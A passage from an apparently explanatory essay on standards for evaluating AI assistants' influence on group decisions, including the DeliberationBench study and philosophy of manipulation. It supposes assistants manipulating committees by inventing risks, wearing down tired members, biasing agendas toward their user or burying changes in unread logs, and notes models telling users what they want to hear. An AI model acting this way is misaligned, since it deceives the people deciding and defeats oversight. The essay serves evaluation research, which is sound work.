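| Private use of a position of trust? | Yes, if the chair is supposed to be impartial | Yes, if drawing maps is supposed to be an impartial task | Yes, if the official is supposed to inform the committee |
| Rejection by participants who learn how it was done? | Probably, since three of the five prefer A to B | By X supporters, but perhaps not by Y supporters | Uncertain until members see both wordings |

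**Deception** is wrong, but influence over a procedure can be harmful without it. A gerrymander drawn openly still leaves X without a seat. Disclosing the influence may not help much. Noggle describes the political theorist Andrew Sabl's idea of "heresthetic overload", in which politicians release huge amounts of information along with a convenient interpretation. Sabl thinks this works especially well with procedures, because they are so complicated that outsiders seldom have good reason to learn them. An AI assistant could disclose every change to an agenda in a log that no member has time to read.

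**Breach of an agreed rule** is usually the easiest standard to apply, because an evaluator can compare the record of a meeting with the rules. But under this standard all three cases count as harmless, and so would the Beanstalk attack, because the attacker followed the project's own rules. A group that relied on this standard alone would have to foresee every loophole, and the people who write the rules could exempt their own tactics.

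**Unequal influence** depends on whether the evaluator compares individuals or groups. On the map, individuals are formally equal because every voter has one vote in a district of five, but the groups are unequal because six X supporters elect nobody and nine Y supporters elect all three representatives. Treating all unequal influence as harmful can also rule out too much, since chairs, experts and good speakers all have more influence than other members, and few groups would want to eliminate that. Scale also matters, because a chair with a slight preference affects one committee, but an AI assistant with the same preference could affect every committee that uses it, always in the same direction.

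**Private use of a position of trust** explains why the same tactic can be acceptable for one person and wrong for another. Noggle suggests that tactics such as gerrymandering may be power grabs, in which somebody exploits rules meant for another purpose. On this view, setting an agenda or drawing a map is supposed to be an administrative task, and using it to win is wrong. But people can disagree about what a task is for. A legislature's majority leader may openly use the agenda to advance the party's programme, and voters can know this when they choose the party. An AI assistant that schedules meetings has no such mandate, so this standard is easier to apply to it than to most politicians.

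**Rejection by informed participants** resembles a definition of manipulation by the political scientist James Fishkin. As Noggle quotes him, a message manipulates people if it is meant to change their views in a way they would not accept after thinking about it under good conditions. An evaluator could apply this idea to a procedure by explaining it to participants and asking whether they would keep it. Asking only whether they are satisfied would not be enough, as Plott and Merlob's experiments showed. Participants tend to object to any procedure when they lose and approve of it when they win, so it would help to ask people who understand the procedure but don't yet know which option it favours.

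None of these standards works for every case. Breaking an agreed rule is good evidence of harm, because the group has already said what it expects, but following the rules is weak evidence that nothing went wrong. When an AI assistant has followed the rules, an evaluator could ask whether it would have made the same procedural choices if it had been working for the other side. If the chair's assistant puts A first when its user wants B and last when its user wants A, it is using the agenda to win.

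#### Does harm require intent?

Two of the five standards depend on somebody's purpose. Deception normally involves an intention to mislead, and private use of a position means using it for one's own ends. The other three can apply to an accident such as the butterfly ballot. Most of the Democrats misled by the design would surely have rejected it if they had known its effect.

The distinction matters for AI systems because it is often unclear whether they intend anything. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy describes an imaginary algorithm that tries different versions of a website and keeps those that lead more people to vote for a certain candidate. It might arrive at tactics we would call manipulative if a person had chosen them. Some philosophers would say that the algorithm manipulates only in a loose sense. Others apply a weaker requirement to people and algorithms alike. Marcia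 Baron thinks recklessness about one's methods can be enough if one aims to get one's way, and Michael Klenk defines manipulation partly as not caring whether an influence reveals good reasons. An evaluator can record the effect on a decision first and then consider intent separately, which matters more for blame than for the remedy.

### Standards for changes of belief

Changing people's beliefs also isn't wrong in itself, since teachers and honest campaigners do it all the time. Suppose an AI assistant persuades one A supporter on the committee to prefer B, which changes the decision. It might do this in any of three ways:

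- It invents a safety risk in A.
- It keeps praising B late in a long meeting, until the tired member warms to it.
- It shows the member accurate but distressing photographs of the kind of accident that A makes more likely.

If **falsehood** is the standard, only the invented risk is harmful. This standard is practical because evaluators can check claims against evidence, and it would cover the many inaccurate claims that models made in the *Science* trial. But it omits pressure, flattery and misleading selections of true facts. It also covers honest mistakes, which are a fault in the assistant but not obviously manipulation.

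**Bypassed reasoning** seems to fit the tired member best. The member who hears about the invented risk does reason about it, but from a false premise. The photographs are harder to classify because they work through emotion, which may be appropriate if the accident is a real danger. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy discusses the similar case of graphic warnings about smoking, which do not seem manipulative even when they tell people nothing new. It also points out that the standard covers hardly any ordinary manipulation if "bypassing" means avoiding a person's reasoning altogether, but covers even dressing up for a job interview if it means any influence that isn't rational.

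**Damage to the person's interests** could apply to all three methods or to none, depending on whether B is worse for the member. Of the three standards, it is the closest to the test in the European Union's AI Act. Yet most people think manipulation can be wrong even when it benefits its target, and according to the encyclopedia, few philosophers, if any, hold that harm to the target is the only reason it is wrong. In a group decision, the standard also leaves out harm to other people, so it would not be met if the member gained from B and the other four lost.

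Many philosophers think manipulation is usually wrong to some extent but that other considerations can outweigh this. For instance, tricking a terrorist into revealing where a bomb is might be justified, although an honest method would be better if one were available. An evaluator who accepts this view should report that an assistant used a manipulative method even if the result was good.

### Comparing AI influence with public deliberation

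Another approach compares an AI system's influence with that of a process people already trust. *DeliberationBench* (Hewitt, Kroner Dale and de Font-Reaulx, 2026) uses deliberative polls, which Fishkin developed in the 1980s. Organisers survey a random sample of citizens, give them balanced briefing materials, have them discuss the issues in small groups and question competing experts, and then survey them again. The benchmark is the average change in opinion on each proposal. People can accept this benchmark without agreeing on which way opinion should move, if they think the process is fair.

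Hewitt and colleagues took 65 proposals from four American polls held between 2019 and 2023. The subjects included taxes, climate policy, voting systems and how chatbots should behave. They asked 4,088 Americans to rate proposals on one topic, from 0 to 10, before and after talking to one of six models, such as GPT-5 or Claude Sonnet 4. Three quarters of participants discussed the topic of the proposals, and the rest talked about travel. Nobody told the models to persuade anyone.

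Opinions tended to move in the same direction as they had in the deliberative polls. The association was statistically significant for both the political proposals (p = 0.02) and those about chatbots (p = 0.01). There was no detectable association among people who had talked about travel, so merely using a chatbot does not explain the result. The six models had very similar effects, although participants rated some as much more accurate and enjoyable than others.

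The polls brought people closer together, but the conversations with AI did not. In the polls on political issues, the gap between the average Democrat and the average Republican shrank by 0.31 points. After the conversations, it was almost unchanged, at 0.03 points wider. The overall spread of opinion increased by about 0.1 points, though not significantly more than in the control group. Hewitt and colleagues suggest that the models' replies may have matched what users wanted to hear, but they did not test this.

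The difference in spread could matter for a vote. Suppose five people rate a proposal 6, 6, 6, 1 and 1, so the average is 4 and three support it. If their ratings change to 4, 4, 10, 3 and 3, the average rises to 4.8 but only one person still supports the proposal. An AI system could therefore move average opinion in the same direction as a deliberative poll and still reverse the majority.

Kroner Dale, de Font-Reaulx and Hewitt acknowledge in *AI is changing our minds. When is that a good thing?* that the benchmark cannot rule out faulty arguments or one-sided presentation, since a model might use either to move people in the "right" direction. They therefore want developers to use it alongside tests of accuracy and balance, and not to train models to match the polls. They consider a correlation of zero or below concerning, but do not claim that a perfect correlation would be ideal, since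 an AI system could sometimes inform people better than a poll does.

The standard also has weaknesses. Somebody has to write the briefing materials and choose the experts, and a different random sample of citizens might have changed their minds in other ways. Polls go out of date, which is why the researchers left out immigration. All the data come from the United States.

DeliberationBench measures only the belief route, but its idea could also be useful for procedures. An evaluator could compare decisions by groups whose agenda an AI assistant sets with decisions by similar groups that draw the order of votes by lot or follow their own rules. As with the polls, people would have to agree only that the standard of comparison was fair, not on which option should win.

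### One word or two?

Philosophers often use an example by Joel Rudinow to discuss what counts as manipulation. A man asks a psychiatric clinic to admit him, and the admitting officer refuses. He threatens to make a scene on top of a water tower, and leaves. Half an hour later, the police bring him back, believing that he is a danger to himself, and the clinic admits him. The man changed what the police believed, but he never fooled the admitting officer, and got admitted by changing the situation the officer faced.

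Rudinow thought that the man had manipulated both. Riker also used the word "manipulation" broadly, and Ruth Faden, Tom Beauchamp, Nancy King and Anne Barnhill apply it to changes to a person's situation or options as well. Claudia Mills prefers to reserve the word for influence on a person's internal states, and Joseph Raz's contrast between manipulation and coercion suggests the same narrower use. Noggle calls the two kinds "psychological" and "situational" manipulation, and compares them to a trick and a trap. A trick gets people to choose one option while leaving the others open, whereas a trap closes options off.

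Noggle also divides situational manipulation by whether it changes anyone's decision. A "wrecking amendment" makes a bill so unattractive that its own supporters vote it down. Gerrymandering changes who wins although everyone votes as before. The case of the man at the clinic is like a wrecking amendment, because the officer decides differently the second time. A test of people's behaviour could therefore detect some situational manipulation, but not gerrymandering.

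The strongest reason to call both kinds of influence "manipulation" is that either can stop people from getting what they would otherwise have chosen. But in Noggle's account, psychological manipulation interferes with how people form their intentions, while situational manipulation leaves those intentions alone and limits people's ability to act on them. The boundary between the two is also hard to draw. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy raises the question of how to classify somebody who threatens to end a friendship unless a friend gives in. The threat changes the friend's options, but it seems to act on the friend's mind as directly as many deceptions do.

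Some philosophers doubt that the definition of manipulation matters much. Sophie Gibert argues that manipulation is wrong only when it infringes some other right, so the useful question is which right it infringes. Barnhill recommends identifying the feature of an influence that people object to and asking whether it is a problem. Under either approach, someone can object that the chair had no authority to add the two newcomers, without first proving that adding them was manipulation.

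For evaluators, the practical case for separate scores is stronger than the case for either definition. Suppose two AI assistants each change the decision in 10 out of 100 committees, one by inventing risks and the other by adding members. A single manipulation score would be 10 percent for both, but fact-checking would help only with the first, and restricting access to the membership list would help only with the second.

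Evaluators should also score the size of an effect separately from any objection to it, because an assistant that changes ten decisions with accurate evidence may have done nothing wrong. For the second assistant, an evaluator might report that it changed ten decisions through the procedure, seven by adding members without authority to do so and three by adding members the chair had approved. Readers could then agree on what the assistant did even if they disagree about whether the last three changes were harmful.
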